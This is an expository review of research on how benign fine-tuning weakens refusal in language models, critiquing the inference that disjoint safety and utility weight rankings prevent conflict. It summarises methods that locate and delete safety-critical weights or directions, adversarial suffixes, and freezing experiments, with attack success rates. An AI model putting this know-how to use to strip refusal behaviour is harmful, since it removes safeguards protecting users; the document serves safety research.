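# How fine-tuning can erode refusal in language models when safety and utility weights do not overlap

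## Refusal, fine-tuning and the inference from separate weights

Developers train language models to refuse, or decline to answer, harmful requests. This training comes late, after the model has learned language and general knowledge from a very large body of text. Refusal, like everything else the model has learned, is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it replies to a prompt. Companies, universities and hobbyists often fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on their own data, such as medical questions or school mathematics. Fine-tuning is benign when the data contain no harmful content. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that benign fine-tuning can make a model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse.

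Several groups have ranked a model's weights by their importance for refusal and again by their importance for ordinary tasks, and found that the tops of the two lists hardly overlap. This finding may be correct, but it does not imply that refusal and usefulness do not conflict inside the model, or that training for one will not harm the other.

### Hidden states, weights and training

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that much of this research uses, has 32 of them. The vector that one layer passes to the next for each token is the hidden state. Inside a layer, an attention block mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a second block, the MLP (multilayer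 perceptron), transforms each token's vector on its own. Each block adds its result to what came in, so that, roughly,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ),

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ. After the last layer one more matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token. The model emits a token, appends it to the text and runs again. At this level a refusal is just a high score for tokens such as "I'm sorry" where the reply begins.

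The weights are the entries of the matrices inside the blocks. They stay fixed while the model answers, but the hidden states fed into the matrices change with every prompt, so the outputs change too.

Linear probes and activation patching are two common ways to examine hidden states. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from the hidden states, such as whether the prompt is harmful. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the model does. The experimenter replaces a hidden state in one model with the matching state from another model, given the same prompt, and checks whether the behaviour changes.

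Language models learn to refuse through ordinary training. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods as supervised instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, constitutional AI (in which a model judges answers against written principles) and optimization on preference data. In supervised tuning, the simplest of these, the developer pairs harmful requests with written refusals and adjusts the weights until the model is likely to produce those refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used about 10,000 toxic prompts and refusals that GPT-4o had written, and their model answered none of the harmful prompts in their test. A version trained on only 256 examples also answered none.

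Fine-tuning for a task repeats the operation with other data. Given prompts x and desired answers y, the trainer looks for weights θ that make the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x; θ)

as small as possible. At each step the computer works out the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. The step's size depends on the learning rate. Harmful requests appear nowhere in this formula when the data are benign, so nothing in it penalises a loss of refusal.

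Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the popular alternative, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The trained weights are typically less than 1% of the total, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026).

### Measuring the loss of refusal

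The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers. The term comes from security research, but it is used even when no one is attacking the model. Two common test sets are AdvBench and HEx-PHI. AdvBench is a list of 520 harmful instructions that Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023. HEx-PHI grew out of the 330 prompts that Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote for *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, thirty for each of eleven uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited.

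Researchers can use keyword matching or another language model to judge whether a reply is a refusal or an answer. Keyword matching treats a reply as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase. Model graders vary in strictness. Qi and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted only those that scored 5. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and it is usually safer to compare results from before and after fine-tuning within one paper.

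### What benign fine-tuning does to refusal

Qi and colleagues first showed that a deliberate attack, fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples, raised the share of replies given the highest harmfulness score to 80% in Llama-2-7b-Chat and about 92% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They argued that developers might also weaken refusal by accident. To test this in a separate experiment, they fine-tuned both models on two everyday collections of instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly, for a single pass through the data. For Llama, they updated all the weights and used the officially recommended settings. They also used the same system prompt for the original and tuned models, so that it could not account for any difference.

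Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the share of harmful responses from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised it from 0.6% to 12.1% in Llama and from 4.5% to 23.9% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training Llama on a set of questions about images raised it from zero to 18.8%. These increases were much smaller than those from the harmful data, but they appeared in every case, and users would cause them without meaning to.

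Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations. The model might forget its safety training as new training overwrites old, or there might be an inherent tension between being helpful and being harmless. Their experiment could not distinguish between the two.

Later work has mostly confirmed the effect. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment on two newer open models with five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. Harmfulness rose substantially every time, but the results varied widely between seeds. A small Llama model tuned on Dolly for four epochs (passes through the data) complied with 73% of unsafe requests under one seed and 82% under another. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and *Benign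 Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take sound as input. By November 2026, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) treated the effect as known and focused on repairing it.

Guo and colleagues report the largest increases in attack success rate (ASR). Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B from 6.2% to 75.4%, and that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 7.3% to 63.6%. The Llama result is harder to interpret because the model lost more than refusal: its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. The Qwen result is clearer because that model's MMLU score fell by less than five points.

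Training settings explain a good part of this. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor optimization choices cause much of the damage others had attributed to an inherent trade-off. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, the attack success rate (ASR), measured by keyword matching, was 16%. Searching for better learning rates, batch sizes and related settings lowered it to 4.6% and slightly raised the model's instruction-following score. Fine-tuning on a third instruction set, ORCA, did almost no harm even without this search. Guo and colleagues trained at a learning rate that Kim and colleagues had found damaging, which probably accounts for some of the collapse they saw. Even with tuned settings, two other models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3, answered 13% and 18% of the AdvBench prompts, and all three tuned models did somewhat worse on complicated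 but harmless requests.

The training data also matter. When Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself, most of the harm disappeared. Fine-tuning evidently erodes refusal far more when it pulls the model towards text it would not otherwise have produced.

The measured effect of fine-tuning on safety can also depend on when and how safety is tested. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models with LoRA on five benign datasets and found that safety often fell in the first epoch or two and then recovered. One Qwen model gave harmful replies to 27% of the test prompts before training and 8% after training on school mathematics. Its rate appeared to be 49% after training on multiple-choice science questions, but it was answering many safety prompts with a single letter, and the automatic judge had marked many of these meaningless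 replies as unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B appeared safer or less safe after the mathematics training depending on which set of harmful prompts they used.

Benign fine-tuning does not always weaken refusal, and some published figures overstate the effect. But it weakens refusal often enough, across enough models and laboratories, that an argument implying it should not happen must contain an error.

### The inference

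The argument runs as follows.

1. Refusal depends on a set of weights, S.
2. Performance on the ordinary task depends on a set of weights, U.
3. S and U are disjoint: no weight belongs to both.
4. So training the model for the task leaves refusal alone.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, discuss a similar inference about directions instead of individual weights, and call it "false reassurance". They also give the best argument for it. Suppose that refusal is sensitive to only d directions in a weight space of n dimensions, and that training on an unrelated task changes the weights in a direction that is random with respect to refusal. The expected share of the change (by squared length) that falls in the sensitive directions is then d/n. With a thousand sensitive directions and eight billion weights, that is about one part in eight million. Refusal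 would therefore be safe if fine-tuning updates were random, but they are not, because they come from gradients computed through the same network that produces refusals.

The weak point in the numbered version is the phrase "depends on". Read strictly, line 1 means that the weights in S entirely determine refusal, so changing any other weights would have no effect on it. The conclusion then follows if task training changes only weights outside S. But the scoring methods identify only the weights that matter most by some measure, and lower-ranked weights may also matter, individually or together. The condition on task training also fails in ordinary full fine-tuning, which changes any weight with a non-zero gradient, whether or not it is in S.

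### Three meanings of "conflict"

The claim that refusal and task performance "do not conflict" can have three meanings. It can mean that there is no interference, which occurs when training on one objective makes behaviour on the other worse. It can mean that there is no gradient conflict, which occurs when the gradients of the two losses have a negative inner product at the current weights. Or it can mean that there is no trade-off, so a single setting of the weights can do as well on both objectives as separate settings do on each.

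Any of these can occur without the other two, even in a model with just two weights, a and b. Suppose the refusal loss is (a − b)², so that refusal is perfect when the weights are equal and worsens as they move apart. The table shows the results of training on three tasks using only the task loss.

| What occurs | Task loss | Weights (a, b) before → after | Refusal loss before → after | Inner product of gradients at the start | Weights that make both losses zero |
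|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference only | (a − 1)² | (0, 0) → (1, 0) | 0 → 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Gradient conflict only | a² + 9b² | (2, 1) → (0, 0) | 1 → 0 | −28 | (0, 0) |
| Trade-off only | (a − b − 1)² | (3, 0) → (2, 1) | 9 → 1 | 48 | none |

In the interference case, refusal starts out perfect, so its loss is at a minimum and its gradient is zero. The task gradient therefore cannot oppose it. One training step with a learning rate of one half moves a to 1, leaves b unchanged and damages refusal, although setting both weights to 1 would have served both aims. With very small steps, the gradients would begin to oppose each other just after the start, because such steps can raise the refusal loss only where the two gradients conflict. A measurement at the starting weights would miss this conflict. The same applies to real models, since a model fresh from safety training should be near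 a minimum of its refusal loss.

Under gradient conflict alone, b shrinks faster than a, and the gap between them widens before it closes. Someone who looked only at the first step would predict harm that the full training does not cause. In the trade-off case, no weights can satisfy both the task, which needs a gap of 1, and refusal, which needs a gap of 0. But the model starts with a gap of 3, so training for the task still improves refusal.

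Experiments on full-sized models also distinguish the meanings, though less clearly. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely each one's gradient resembled the gradient from openly harmful training data. This similarity is a common proxy for conflict with refusal. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 examples with the least similar gradients. The ASR was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Choosing low-conflict data helped, but the model still answered more than half the harmful prompts. With a second ranking method, one of their three versions of the model did worse on the low-conflict examples than on the random ones.

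Interference does not establish a trade-off either. Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own solutions and a program rewards the correct ones. Supervised training for mathematics raised the rate of harmful replies by about 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning on mathematics and code lowered it by about three. The supervised models came from other groups and had learned from different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, but it shows that a model can get better at reasoning without losing refusal. If better settings keep the skill and recover most of the refusal, as in the result from Kim and colleagues, the original loss was largely avoidable. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs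 in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, examine mathematically whether some loss is unavoidable, deriving limits that vary with the similarity of the data and the shape of the safety loss.

In line 4 of the inference, disjoint weights are supposed to rule out interference. They would rule out all three if each objective depended only on its own weights. The two gradients would then have no non-zero entry in common, so their inner product would be zero, and one could set each group of weights to its own optimum without disturbing the other. Disjoint rankings don't guarantee any of this. In the interference case above, the task depends only on a, while refusal depends on both a and b. A method that assigned a to the task and b to refusal would report no overlap, but one step of task training would still ruin refusal by changing a, even though b stayed the same.

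## How safety weights and utility weights are located and compared

Scoring procedures determine the sets S and U in the inference. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied one such procedure to Meta's Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights to look for the smallest set of weights that contributes to refusal and to nothing else. Several later studies build on this procedure.

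The comparison used two collections of prompts and replies. The safety collection paired 420 of the AdvBench instructions with the refusals Llama-2-7B-chat gave, and the other 100 instructions were kept for testing. The utility collection was a cleaned version of Alpaca with anything related to safety filtered out. Each scoring run drew 128 prompt-reply pairs from one collection. Using whole refusals or only their opening words made little difference to the results.

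### Scoring single weights

Wei and colleagues used two scores from research on pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights it can do without. For the weight W_ij, in row i and column j of a matrix, the SNIP score is

SNIP(W_ij) = average over the dataset of |W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij|,

where L is the loss on the recorded reply. The product estimates how much the loss would change if someone set that weight to zero. The absolute value has to come before the averaging. In a trained model the gradients from different examples largely cancel, so averaging first would give almost every weight a score near zero.

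The Wanda score is

Wanda(W_ij) = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖,

where X_j lists the values that the matrix's j-th input takes over all the tokens in the replies, and ‖X_j‖ is the length of that list as a vector. This estimates how much the matrix's own output would change without the weight. It involves no loss and no gradient, so a weight can score high even if later layers ignore what it contributes.

Wei and colleagues then ranked the weights within each row of each matrix. They called the top q% by safety score Sˢ(q) and the top p% by utility score Sᵘ(p). Every row contributes the same share to each list, however much or little it matters to refusal. Finally they subtracted one list from the other:

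S(p, q) = Sˢ(q) − Sᵘ(p).

Set difference leaves the weights that rank high for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. These weights cannot overlap with Sᵘ(p), because the subtraction removes every shared weight. The same would happen with two random rankings, or with two rankings for the same task made from different samples. When a paper uses set difference to find its safety-critical weights, their disjointness from the utility weights is therefore a consequence of the method rather than a finding about the model.

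### Scoring directions

Wei and colleagues named a second version of the method ActSVD. It works with directions in a layer's output, which the paper calls ranks. They ran the recorded replies through the model, collected the outputs WX of each weight matrix W, and applied singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If the columns of U are the top r directions, then UUᵀW is the rank-r matrix that best reproduces the layer's outputs on that data.

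Doing this for both collections gives two projections, Πˢ for refusal and Πᵘ for ordinary tasks. The part to remove is

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W.

Here Πˢ keeps the part of the output that matters most on the refusals, and I − Πᵘ removes its component along the top utility directions. The result is perpendicular to those directions, again by construction.

### What removal did

Wei and colleagues tested the located sets by setting their weights to zero. With p and q both at 5, the set difference contained 2.41% of the model's weights. Removing them raised the 7B model's attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 0 to 92%, while its average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and reading fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Other settings that removed between 1% and 3% of the weights gave similar results, and accuracy stayed above 0.5.

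The fall from 0.58 to 0.51 is a larger loss of ability than it looks, because it removes about a third of the model's advantage over random guessing. Guessing would score about 0.38, since three of the six tests offer two answers and the other three usually offer four. The ASR also needs some caution because it is measured by keyword matching, which counts even a garbled reply as a success.

Removing directions separated safety from utility more cleanly than removing individual weights. Removing the top six safety directions out of 4,096, while sparing the top 96 utility directions, raised the attack success rate to 71% and left accuracy at 0.58. Deleting a small fraction of individual weights mostly weakened resistance to deliberate attack. The original 13B model answered none of the harmful requests that carried an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to defeat refusal. After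 0.53% of its weights were deleted, it answered 84% of them, but only 13% of harmful requests without a suffix.

When Wei and colleagues instead deleted the weights that ranked highest for safety, without first subtracting those that also ranked high for utility, refusal disappeared but accuracy dropped to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. Deleting the single most important safety direction reduced accuracy to 0.38. The model evidently needs the weights that matter most for refusal to produce sensible text at all. Deleting a small set of weights can damage refusal far more than general ability, but only if the weights that refusal shares with other tasks are excluded first.

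They also compared their method with linear probes. Using the activations of a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention block), a probe could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy for more than half of the 7B model's 1,024 heads. But deleting the heads with the best probes damaged refusal less than deleting the weights in the set difference, at any given level of model accuracy.

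### The Jaccard index and its chance level

To compare two lists before any subtraction, researchers usually report the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU):

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The Jaccard index of the safety and utility sets runs from 0, when they share no weights, to 1, when they are identical. A value is hard to interpret without knowing what overlap to expect by chance. If each set were a random 5% of the weights, they would share about 5% of 5%, or 0.25% of all weights, and together cover 5 + 5 − 0.25 = 9.75%. The index would then be 0.25/9.75, or about 0.026. It would be about 0.005 for two random 1% sets and 0.33 for two random halves of the model.

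In the removal experiment on the 7B model, subtracting the top 5% of utility weights from the top 5% of safety weights left 2.41 percentage points, so the other 2.59 were in both sets. More than half of the top safety weights were therefore also top utility weights. The index is 2.59/(10 − 2.59), or about 0.35, which is fourteen times the chance level. At a cut-off of 1%, the index falls to about 0.23, but this is 45 times the chance level for that cut-off.

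For Llama-2, then, the claim that the two lists hardly overlap applies to what is left after subtraction. Wei and colleagues also found less overlap in MLP layers than in attention layers, both for single weights and for directions, with sharp peaks in certain layers.

### Sorting whole units

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, scored larger pieces. Their unit is a channel, one coordinate of the vector inside an attention or MLP block, together with the weights that write to it and read from it. Its importance on a dataset is

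I_j = variance of channel j across the examples × squared length of the weights that read from it.

A channel that had the same value on every harmful prompt would score zero for safety, even if that value helped trigger refusal.

Li and Kim sorted the model's units into four groups using a safety score I_S and a utility score I_U for each unit. Units with the smallest I_S + I_U are redundant. Units at one extreme of I_S − I_U are safety-only, and those at the other extreme are utility-only. The remaining "complex" units serve both aims. Li and Kim chose the group sizes by deleting different proportions of units and measuring the effect on safety and utility tests. The table shows the effect of deleting each group.

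| Units deleted | Share of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Accuracy | ASR with / without system prompt | Share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Accuracy | ASR with / without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.3% | 3% / 18% | – | 61.2% | 2% / 29% |
| Safety-only | 1.3% | 56.9% | 19% / 84% | 1.4% | 57.6% | 80% / 93% |
| Utility-only | 13.3% | 42.7% | 23% / 48% | 6.8% | 44.4% | 16% / 24% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 55.5% | 6% / 19% | 6.6% | 60.8% | 1% / 24% |

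The units outside the other three groups, about 71% of Llama-2's and 85% of Llama-3's, make up the complex group. Li and Kim describe safety and utility as "deeply intertwined", with relatively few units specialised for one or the other. The 1.3% figure alone could wrongly suggest that the model has a small safety module separate from a large utility module.

The groups are also less distinct than their labels suggest. Deleting Llama-2's utility-only units raised the ASR without a system prompt from 18% to 48%. Some of that increase may come from incoherent output being counted as successful attacks, since the deletion also badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. But the increase does not fit the label, which implies that these units play no part in refusal. After Li and Kim fine-tuned Llama-2 on Dolly and sorted the units again, more than half of the safety-only units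 had moved into the complex group.

The size of a safety set also depends on its definition. Li and Kim looked for the largest set whose removal harms refusal but preserves utility. An earlier method by Zhao and colleagues looks for the smallest set whose removal breaks refusal, and it selects about 0.4% of the same Llama-2 model. Li and Kim also disagree with Wei and colleagues about whether freezing the located weights protects refusal during fine-tuning.

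### Whether the same weights turn up twice

If refusal had a fixed location in a model, different collections of harmful prompts should lead to the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* with four published location methods, counting SNIP and Wanda as one. They ran each method on ten safety datasets: the one from the method's original paper and nine samples from a single public collection. They computed the IoU of all ten resulting sets at once, so a weight counted as shared only if all ten runs had selected it.

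| Method | What it selects | IoU of the ten safety sets | IoU after subtracting utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns of matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in a LoRA adapter | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover different models and cut-offs. The 0.01 comes from Mistral-7B, and the other two models tested with NLSR gave 0.39 and 0.45.

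Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable region that is independent of the data, and that such a region may not exist. The figures support the first conclusion better than the second. On Llama-2-7B, SNIP reached a ten-way IoU of 0.36 at the 5% cut-off. This is far above chance, since ten random sets of 5% of the weights in a model this size would almost certainly have none in common. The methods seem to find a stable core surrounded by weights that vary with the data.

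Subtracting the utility weights lowered the IoU of the ten safety sets for every method and every model. This can happen only if utility weights make up a larger share of the weights common to all ten sets than of the weights found in at least one of them. The weights that stay in the safety set from one dataset to the next are therefore disproportionately weights that ordinary tasks also use. The purely safety weights that remain after subtraction depend more on which harmful prompts the researcher picked.

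The source of the prompts mattered even when their subject did not change much. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3, adding a ninth sample from the public collection reduced the IoU after subtraction by only 3.3%, but adding the original paper's dataset last reduced it by 23.7%. Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets closer in meaning tended to give more similar sets of weights (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77, though from only ten pairs), but with SafeNeuron the link was weak.

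The fourth method Li and colleagues tested, SafeLayer, looks for a run of consecutive layers. Its first step finds where hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts begin to diverge, and this happened in the same middle layers whichever harmful prompts they used. The second step finds the exact boundaries by scaling the weights in a candidate range up or down and counting how often the model refuses innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. They could not reproduce the published counts. When they changed the set of innocent questions, the peak that should mark the boundary moved, appearing in Llama-2 at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29.

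Other work has found more stability. *NeST* (2026) locates safety neurons with linear probes and reports that the method selected similar sets when the random seed changed (an average Jaccard index of 0.77) or the source of harmful prompts changed (0.90). These figures compare two sets at a time, which is a much easier test than finding overlap among all ten. Probes also find where a model represents harmfulness, and Wei and colleagues' experiment with attention heads shows that these locations can differ from the ones refusal depends on. Changing the language of the prompts is a harder test. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that safety neurons located in English overlap fairly well with those located in other widely used languages, while the sets for languages with little training data overlap less, both with English and with one another.

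### Several circuits for one behaviour

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced importance scores with a search. It attached an on-off switch to every neuron (here, one row of a weight matrix) in the MLP blocks and trained the switches while the weights stayed fixed. The training rewarded leaving as few neurons on as possible, having those neurons produce refusals by themselves, and having the switched-off neurons produce harmful answers by themselves. The paper calls the resulting set of neurons a refusal circuit.

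They applied this to base models, which have had no safety training but still refuse some harmful requests. In Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the circuit took up less than 1% of the MLP neurons. With only those neurons active and the attention blocks intact, the models refused every harmful prompt from a dataset that the search had not used, up from 48%, 35% and 16%. That test contained only harmful prompts, so a circuit that refused everything would have done equally well. Deleting the circuit, which is a more informative test, raised the attack success rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, from between 33% and 48% to around 90% in all three models. Deleting the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

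Running the search several times on the same version of Llama-3 gave different circuits, with an average Jaccard index of 0.26, where chance would give less than 0.01. If the circuits are of equal size, two of them share about 41% of their neurons on average, but each could produce refusal without the neurons found only in the others. This model therefore has several sets of weights that fit the description in line 1 of the inference, "a set of weights" on which refusal depends. Showing that one of these sets does not overlap with the utility weights does not show that the others don't.

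The circuit also changes while a model learns to refuse. Yu and colleagues followed it through 20 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) early in Llama-3's safety training, starting each search from the previous checkpoint's circuit. The overlap between circuits at neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and the overlap with the base model's circuit fell to about 0.60. These figures probably understate how much the set of possible circuits changed, because starting from the previous circuit favours high overlap.

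Yu and colleagues suspected that safety training reduces some abilities because it also changes utility weights. To test this, they trained the models to refuse while allowing only the circuit to change. Supervised training with an ordinary LoRA adapter lowered Llama-3's score on GSM8K from 50.3% to 45.8%, while training restricted to the circuit lowered it only to 48.9%. Training restricted to an equally small random set of neurons lowered it to 49.1%, so the small size of the update, rather than its location, seems to have limited the loss. Location did matter for refusal. Over four training seeds, the average attack success rate on HarmBench was 5.5% with the circuit and 20.3% with random neurons.

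### Refusal by layer and by block

Transplanting weights between models is another way to locate refusal. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. Their larger test used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. Copying all the MLP weights made the second model refuse 61 of them, and copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. These two sets of refusals cover at most 69 prompts, so refusing the remaining 31 or more required more than either type of weight alone.

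Among the MLP weights, those in layers 8 to 11 had the most consistent effect. The researchers divided the layers into blocks of four and added them one at a time, choosing at each step the block that added the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six combinations of model and test set, but by themselves they produced only 13 refusals out of 100.

The effects of the blocks were not additive. In one test with a Llama-3.1 model, copying any one of the eight blocks alone produced no refusals. Copying six of them together produced 8 refusals out of 30, and adding a seventh cut this to 4. Scoring each block separately would have given all eight a zero. SNIP and Wanda likewise score each weight as if it were the only one to change, so they can miss weights that matter only in combination.

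The model that received all the MLP weights refused 61 harmful prompts, but it also refused 33 out of 100 harmless ones, compared with 2 for the model that received the attention weights. At least in this pair of models, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts appear to depend largely on the same weights.

### What an overlap figure measures

An overlap figure compares the weights whose removal is expected to damage safety most with those whose removal is expected to damage utility most. Both sets depend on the chosen examples and cut-off. Fine-tuning shifts a great many weights slightly but seldom removes one, and a weight can be sensitive to a small shift even if removing it would do little damage.

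A weight with a lower SNIP score can affect refusal more when fine-tuning changes it, because the score depends on the weight's current value as well as its gradient. For example, a weight of 0.001 whose gradient on the refusal loss is 5 has a score of 0.005, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 has a score of 0.01 and ranks higher. If fine-tuning moves each weight by 0.01, the refusal loss changes, to first order, by 0.05 through the first weight and by 0.0002 through the second. The first weight has 250 times the effect, but a cut-off might exclude it from the safety set.

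Weights far below the cut-off can still jointly affect refusal. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights that ranked lowest for safety, the 7B model became slightly better at refusing under an attack that samples several replies to each prompt. The 13B model became worse at this when they deleted the weights with the lowest Wanda scores.

The Jaccard index also does not compare what the members of two sets do. Two sets with no members in common have an index of zero, even though their features can write to the hidden state in nearly the same direction. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of how models handle safety in different languages, pairs the index with a measure of the directions in which each set's features write.

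## Fine-tuning with the safety weights frozen or the original model untouched

If refusal depended only on the safety weights in S, freezing them would protect it from any fine-tuning. Researchers can test this by discarding the gradients for S at each training step, so the weights keep their original values while the rest of the model learns the task. If the model still loses refusal, changes to the other weights must have caused the loss.

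When freezing the safety weights preserves refusal, the result is harder to interpret. Freezing any part of a model leaves fewer weights free to change, so it may protect refusal just by limiting how much training can alter the model, whichever weights are frozen. To show that the choice of weights matters, researchers also have to freeze an equally large set of other weights and find that this protects refusal less.

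### Freezing the top-ranked weights

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples while freezing the weights that ranked highest for safety. The model answered none of 100 AdvBench requests before fine-tuning, and they counted how many it answered afterward.

| Share of weights frozen | ASR after 10 examples | ASR after 50 examples | ASR after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
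| 0 | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The percentages in the first column appear to be shares of the whole model's weights. The original caption calls them fractions of the safety-critical neurons, which could suggest that even the last row left a third of a small safety set unprotected. But Wei and colleagues scored only the matrices inside the transformer blocks, which hold 96.1% of this model's weights, and 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70% of 96.1% gives exactly the five figures. In the last row, then, they froze the top 70% of the scored weights and left only the 30% that ranked lowest for refusal free to change. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the model still answered 89% of the harmful requests.

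The second row counts against the inference just as much. Wei and colleagues froze the weights at the top of the safety ranking, including those that also ranked high for ordinary tasks. The small set whose deletion had destroyed refusal came from the top 5% of the safety ranking. If they ranked the weights in the same way for both experiments, the frozen 9.61% included that whole set, along with many weights that refusal shares with other tasks. Freezing all of them made no measurable difference. Fine-tuning can therefore destroy refusal by changing other weights, even when the weights whose deletion destroys it stay fixed.

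Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning opens alternative pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. They borrow the idea from a study of toxic text in GPT-2, a much smaller model, where safety training left the toxic regions in place and taught the model to bypass them. They argue that new pathways are easy to create because the safety weights are so few. The freezing results fit this explanation, but they would look the same if harmful requests still passed through the original mechanism and it received different inputs.

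Freezing did help with only 10 examples, where the attack success rate (ASR) fell steadily from 53% to 23% as the frozen share grew. But nobody froze the same number of weights at random for comparison, so the drop may have had little to do with which weights were frozen. Training any third of the weights for only a few steps might erode refusal less than training all of them.

### Freezing safety units and shared units

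Li and Kim reached a more favourable conclusion, which they present as a correction to Wei and colleagues. They froze whole units, chosen from the groups they had sorted. In the lighter version, they froze the safety-only units and the complex units most relevant to safety, together 7.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the stricter version, they froze all safety-only and complex units, about 72% of the model, so fine-tuning could change only the units labelled utility-only or redundant.

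The table shows the share of HEx-PHI prompts that drew a reply with the highest harmfulness score from GPT-4.

| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Lighter freeze | Stricter freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
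| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

On Llama-2 with Alpaca, the stricter freeze prevented almost three quarters of the increase. Li and Kim trained the frozen models for twice as many epochs, until their training loss matched or fell below that of the unfrozen models, so weaker learning of the task does not explain the protection. The frozen and unfrozen models also scored about the same on ten tests of general ability. For Llama-2, this is good evidence that much of the lost refusal was avoidable, and so did not reflect a trade-off between safety and utility.

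Freezing protected Llama-3 less. The stricter freeze prevented about a fifth of the increase after fine-tuning on Alpaca and two fifths after Dolly. Li and Kim also froze the first 12 of the model's 32 blocks to save computing power. They suspect that Llama-3 is more fragile because it infers the intention behind a harmful request instead of simply declining.

Even the best results for freezing count against the inference. Under the stricter freeze, training could change only units that, according to the sorting, play no part in refusal, so line 4 of the inference predicts no loss of refusal. Yet the harmful rate rose fifteenfold in Llama-2 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and from 3% to almost 24% in Llama-3 after fine-tuning on Dolly. Either the sorting missed units that refusal depends on, or changes to other units affected refusal indirectly. In both cases, the labels would be a poor guide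 to which changes are safe.

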